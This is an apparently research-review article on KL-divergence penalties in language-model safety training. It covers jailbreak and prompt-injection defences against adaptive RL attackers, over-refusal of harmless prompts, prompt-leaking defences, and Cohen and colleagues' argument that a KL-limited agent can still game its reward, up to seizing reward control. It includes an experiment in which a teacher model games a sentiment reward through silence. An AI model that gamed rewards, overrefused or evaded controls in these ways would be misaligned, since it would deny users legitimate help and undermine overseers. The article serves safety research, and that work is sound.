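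On one set of jailbreaks, BCT cut Gemini's rate of harmful compliance from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. The model answered 75.5 per cent of these, averaged over two tests. With a variant of the training that matches internal activations instead of outputs, it answered 88.3 per cent, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for BCT.

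The loss may be one cause of these refusals. If every plain prompt in the training set is harmful, every target answer is a refusal, so a model can bring the divergence close to zero by refusing everything. Such a model resembles the agent that ignores its observations under a heavy penalty. If the training set also includes harmless prompts with their ordinary answers, refusing everything no longer keeps the divergence low.

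Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reverse the direction. The model being trained answers the altered prompt, and a frozen copy scores the same answer after the plain prompt. For each token the program computes

ln π(yₜ|x̃, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − ln π₀(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

and the expected sum of these terms is KL(attacked‖clean), the direction that is more sensitive to behaviour the attack adds.

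The two methods did about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on 12 and 4 per cent of unseen requests against two Qwen models trained with BCT, and on 0 and 1 per cent against those trained with the new method. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The abstract gives BCT-style training a defence rate of 87 per cent, the introduction gives the attacker a success rate of 87 per cent, and the results section puts the average success rate of attacks at 5 per cent.

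The methods differ more clearly in clean performance. After jailbreak training with BCT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored below 10 per cent on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while the new method preserved much of its ability. In training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong answer, BCT lowered the same model's scores on these tests by 15 to 35 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the new method. The experiment doesn't show that the direction of the divergence caused these differences, because the new method also draws fresh answers at every step, while BCT reuses a fixed set.

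Adaptive attackers are a harder test for language models than fixed attacks, as they were for robots. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) defended five models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the model processes. On gpt-oss-20b, fixed attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time after BCT and 29.6 per cent after activation training. An attacker trained against each model reversed the order, succeeding 57.4 per cent of the time against BCT and 37.0 per cent against activation training. Neither defence protected a small Gemma model. Low divergence on the training prompts is therefore weak evidence that divergence will stay low on prompts an attacker has yet to find.

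An explicit KL penalty can also make a model less sensitive to wording. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images while an adversary shifted the numerical representation of the prompt, and penalised KL(attacked‖clean) at each token. With this method, one Qwen model's average accuracy over seven tests was 52.8 per cent with the usual prompts and 52.7 with changed templates. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 52.2 and 49.2, and training on several templates gave 51.5 and 50.4. Tang and colleagues say that their tests don't establish that the adversary is necessary beyond training on several templates. Changing templates is also a much milder test than having an attacker look for failures.

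### Side effects and detection

Several defences use the divergence on unattacked prompts to check or limit changes to normal behaviour. *RAISED* (2026), a study of prompt injection, computes the KL divergence in both directions between a model before and after defensive training. Fine-tuning on fixed answers and preference training both moved the outputs on harmless inputs, while training on the model's own outputs kept them close. The paper doesn't claim that this drift causes the loss of usefulness. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) includes KL(original‖defended) on harmless requests in the loss of a defence that stops models from revealing their hidden instructions. A low value on harmless prompts suggests that the defence has few side effects, but it doesn't measure robustness, since a model with no defence scores zero.

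Divergence from a model's typical output is a poor way to detect attacks. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Llama 2's output distribution with its average output distribution on harmless prompts. The divergence was between 0.03 and 0.62 nats for individual harmless prompts and between 0.2 and 0.5 for prompts from a standard jailbreak search, so no threshold can separate the two groups. When the researchers also required the search to keep the divergence low, it found no successful jailbreak in 500 steps, although the ordinary search usually needed 20 to 300. This result covers only one search method and one model.

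### Staying close to a base model

Developers also rely on the KL penalty towards the base model as a safeguard when nobody is attacking. The base model has learned to predict human text, so they hope that a model kept close to it will not do what people wouldn't do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail even if the limit on KL divergence holds exactly.

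The argument relies on the fact that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Training a predictor makes KL(demonstrator‖predictor) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖predictor) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖demonstrator). Suppose the human demonstrators never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.001 because it can't rule the action out. KL(demonstrator‖predictor) is then only about 0.001 nats. If the penalty lets KL(agent‖predictor) reach about 6.9 nats, the agent can take the action every time, which makes KL(agent‖demonstrator) infinite.

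A careful predictor has to give some probability to behaviour it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses about how people behave, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns near-maximal reward. Both fit all past data equally well, so the second gets less weight only because its program is longer. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the predictor gives reward-seeking behaviour after the event a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent can then behave that way for the rest of its life with a total divergence from the predictor of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats.

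More data hardly helps, because new situations with short descriptions keep arising. Limiting total variation instead would not be safer. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies the people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least excludes any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

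An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. One copy played a student, and another was trained to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher's total divergence from the base model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned the teacher a safe, neutral score. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies, after which silence was the likely continuation. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent of the time.

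Twenty nats over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 nats per token, but as with the refusal, behaviour changes completely despite the small mean. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as common at 10 nats and more common at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a trained agent can steer a predictor into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test the theorem's more alarming case, in which the agent waits for a new event and then seizes control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to do that.

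One proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it. If one such hypothesis assigns an action zero probability, so does the predictor, and no finite divergence budget allows the agent to take it. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. When the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, which is highly probable, the agent's divergence from the demonstrator can't exceed its divergence from the predictor. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor for a large model.

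### Replies to the argument

In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the paper's remedy works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Cohen and colleagues accept that the remedy may limit superhuman performance. Another commenter doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, since both have to extend past examples to new situations. Someone replied that reward extends further, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led to it. Someone also suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation has to look normal as well as each token. A silent teacher would probably fail that check, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

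Another, more hopeful LessWrong post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, argues that training methods increasingly favour small changes to a policy, which makes a model less likely to adopt a bizarre strategy unless similar ones have already succeeded. A commenter replied that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and barely restrains long-term plans, so a model can still cheat its reward while writing well.

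The KL penalty measurably helps when the reward is flawed. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that reward maximisation alone makes a model's outputs collapse onto a narrow range. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training on an ordinary reward model went much better with the penalty, but training on a reward model that had been taught to give low scores under uncertainty went better without it.

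Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with such a penalty. Some groups have since trained models without it. One of them, cited in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that a model may need to move far from its base model to produce long chains of reasoning. The divergence can still be measured for a model trained without the penalty, but nothing in the training limits it.
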